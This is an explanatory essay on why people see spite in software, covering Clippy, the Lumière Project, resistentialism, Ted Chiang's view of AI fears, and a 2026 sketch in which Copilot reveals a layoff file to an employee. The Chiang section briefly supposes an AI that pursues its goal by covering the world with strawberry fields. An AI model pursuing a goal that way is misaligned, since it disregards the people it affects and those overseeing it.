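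Experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious, or that the evidence is inconclusive, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out. The paper also argues that people who call a chatbot conscious may be expressing different states of mind. Similarly, people who say "Word hates me" may believe it, be joking or just be exasperated.

Believing that an assistant has feelings is very different from believing that it wishes its user ill, but it makes a sincere fear of ill will possible. A user who thinks a program may have feelings can wonder whether it resents the way she talks to it. If she were certain that it felt and wanted nothing, she could only be joking when she said that it hated her.

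### Clippy

In Office 97, Microsoft introduced the Office Assistant, a cartoon character that offered help in a speech balloon. Users could choose among several characters, but most saw the default, a paperclip with eyes called Clippit, which nearly everyone knew as Clippy. When a user typed "Dear" and a name, Clippy displayed a message saying that she seemed to be writing a letter and asking if she wanted help.

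Two lines of research led to Microsoft's Office Assistant. Nass and Reeves had advised Microsoft on software with characters in it, on the theory that people would treat a program socially anyway. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research worked on guessing what users needed. *The Lumière Project* (1998) describes an experiment in which experts in another room watched a copy of each user's Excel screen and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system. When an expert guessed wrongly, users often started experimenting with whatever feature the advice mentioned. The expert took this as proof that the guess was right and sent more of the same advice. If human experts made this mistake, a program that watched only keystrokes and menu choices was likely to make it too.

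Horvitz's prototype estimated the probability that the user needed help and weighed the benefit of helping against the cost of interrupting. Suppose that wanted help saves a user 60 seconds and an unwanted offer wastes 10. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, an offer is worthwhile only when

60*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is more than 1/7, or about 14 percent. Now suppose that half the people who begin a letter want help, that those who want it accept four offers in five, and that the rest always refuse. After one refusal, the probability that this user wants help falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17 percent, so a second offer is just about justified. After two refusals it falls to 0.02/0.52, or about 4 percent, and the program should stop asking.

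The version in Office 97 left out much of this. According to Horvitz and his colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user and used fairly simple rules to determine when the character should appear with a tip. A program like that can make the same offer to someone who has written letters for thirty years as to someone writing her first. It would be insulting if a colleague offered help a tenth time after nine refusals, and many users felt insulted when Clippy did it. Nass himself later complained in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010) that Clippy never learned people's names or preferences, however long they worked with it.

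Clippy's face strengthened the impression of ill will. It blinked, looked around and tapped on the inside of the screen to get attention. Roz Ho, a Microsoft executive, recalled in a 2015 documentary that most of the women in the company's tests thought the characters looked too male and seemed to be leering at them, but her male colleagues couldn't see it. Clippy's eyes suggested that someone was watching, and its advice about what the user was typing seemed to confirm it. A user who wondered why Clippy was watching her had already assumed that it had a reason. A menu entry labelled "Letter template" would have offered much the same help without seeming to watch her.

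Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, examined the dislike in his 2003 thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He found that people's reactions to an assistant depended on how it looked, whether it followed ordinary manners, and what label they or the software gave it. This fits the first of Epley's causes, since people are more likely to judge a character as they would a person when it looks like a person.

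Nass also described a small test of a friendlier Clippy, which asked users whether its help had been useful. If they said no, it displayed a message saying that it was angry too and proposing a complaint to Microsoft about the help system. Nass showed it to 25 computer users and reported that they loved it. This was closer to a demonstration than an experiment, because it had no comparison group. But the new Clippy was no better at helping and only appeared to take the user's side against Microsoft, which suggests that people disliked the original partly because they felt it wasn't on their side.

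Microsoft hid the Assistant by default in Office XP in 2001, made fun of it in advertisements, and dropped it from Office 2007. Today's Copilot has no eyes, but it writes in full sentences and, unlike Clippy, can carry on a conversation.

### Jokes older than the computer

People saw spite in objects long before they had office software. The German writer Friedrich Theodor Vischer called this *die Tücke des Objekts* ("the spite of the object") in an 1879 comic novel. In 1942 the American writer Louise Dickinson Rich, who had been clearing ground for vegetables, joked that all inanimate objects are malevolent and stones are the worst.

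M. R. James's ghost story "The Malice of Inanimate Objects" appeared in an Eton College magazine in 1933. In it, a man named Burton has a series of accidents after George Wilkins, with whom he had quarrelled, kills himself. Burton trips over the string of a kite marked with two red eyes and the letters "I C U", breaks his pipe, trips on a carpet and drops a book in a pond. He dies in a private compartment on the train home with his throat cut, and a napkin on his chest bears Wilkins's name and the Latin for "I did it". James's narrator concludes that "there is something not inanimate" behind such malice. The ill will is Wilkins's, and it works through objects that have no feelings about Burton, much as the bookkeeper's ill will worked through her macro.

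In a 1948 article for *The Spectator*, Paul Jennings invented resistentialism, a parody of Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism in which objects themselves, rather than ghosts, are hostile to people. Its slogan was "Les choses sont contre nous" ("Things are against us"). His evidence included an imaginary experiment in which researchers dropped toast and marmalade on carpets of different quality. The better the carpet, the more often the toast landed marmalade side down.

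This is a good parody because it applies the right test. Clumsiness would ruin cheap and expensive carpets equally often, so if expensive ones were ruined more often, that would suggest malice. Investigators could test a word processor the same way by checking whether it loses important documents more often than trivial ones of the same size and type. The Word fault of 2024 depended on characters in the file name, so a shopping list called "LIST.DOCX" was as likely to be lost as a thesis called "THESIS.DOCX".

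Toast does tend to land butter side down, as people complain, because of the height of tables. The physicist Robert Matthews showed in 1995 that a slice sliding off a table usually has time for only about half a turn before it hits the floor.

The belief that computers crash on the day of the deadline may have a similar explanation. Suppose a program crashes at random, once every 100 hours on average, and a worker uses it for 1,600 hours a year, 80 of them just before a deadline. She can expect 16 crashes a year, 0.8 of them before a deadline, and has about a 55 percent chance of at least one such crash. In an office of 20 such workers, about 11 would have a story about a deadline crash every year. They would tell that story and forget the other crashes. Crashes may also be more common before deadlines because people then work with longer files and keep more programs open.

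### Is it really about companies?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2021 interview that most fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use technology against people. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he argued that technology executives who warn about AI are imagining machines that behave like their own companies. His example was Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that start-ups already pursue growth just as single-mindedly.

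The explanation about capitalism fits many current worries. The people who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs were presumably thinking of employers replacing staff, since a program can't dismiss anyone unless a company lets it. The explanation also fits worries about office features that let employers watch their staff. There is some evidence that people think about the company behind a machine. According to the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud services judged the service provider rather than the computer in front of them.

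Chiang's point about projection explains a different fear, that a machine will pursue its goal even if this harms everyone else. A company that puts its rivals out of business usually doesn't hate them, and the strawberry machine doesn't hate people either. Both are examples of opposition, so the argument doesn't explain the joke about Word well, because the program in the joke wants its user to suffer.

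Neither explanation accounts for the older jokes. No company made Rich's stones, and nobody was using them to cut her wages. Vischer and Jennings were joking about everyday objects that people owned and used themselves. Chiang spoke of most fears, not all of them, and Jennings wasn't afraid of his toast, but that still doesn't explain why people see spite in objects. The psychological experiments explain this better because they concern unpredictable behaviour and the loss of control. A stone stuck in the ground can frustrate a person as much as a spreadsheet that won't open.

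Both accounts can be right about the same office worker. She may curse her computer when the screen freezes because it is unpredictable and in her way. She may also fear a program that counts her emails because of what her manager will do with the count. That fear, unlike her anger at the frozen screen, gives her a reason to read the company's privacy policy.

### Brenda and the restructuring file

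On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, a co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a sketch on TikTok about an employee named Brenda. Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", tells her that her job ends in February and suggests "transition-focused goals". Cheatham plays two colleagues trying to work out how Brenda knew. One explains that Copilot can reach every file on the SharePoint site where the company stores shared documents, and can find what it needs in 0.4 seconds.

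John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explained that the sketch exaggerates when it has Copilot reach every file, because Copilot can search only what its user is allowed to open. Brenda could have opened the restructuring file herself if she had known where to look. But many employees can open far more than anyone intended, because a colleague once shared a folder with the whole company or nobody has checked a group's membership for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

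Before Copilot, many of these files stayed private in practice because searching for them took so much work. If Brenda had permission to open 10,000 files and spent one minute on each, she would need about 167 hours, more than four working weeks. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that businesses had relied on this effort to put off curious people, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He also said that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. His company profits from such worries, and the article gives no details of the cases, but the mechanism he describes follows from how Copilot searches. Other safeguards can also fail, as they did when Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential.

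The sketch is funny partly because Copilot delivers the news so cheerfully. Like Clippy, it offers advice that fits the document but not the person reading it. A viewer could easily take this for cruelty, even though Brenda's employers decided to dismiss her and Copilot revealed the plan they were hiding from her. If anything, the disclosure worked against the company that paid for Copilot. An administrator could prevent the leak by restricting the file to the people who wrote it, but Brenda would then keep drafting goals without knowing that her job ends in February.
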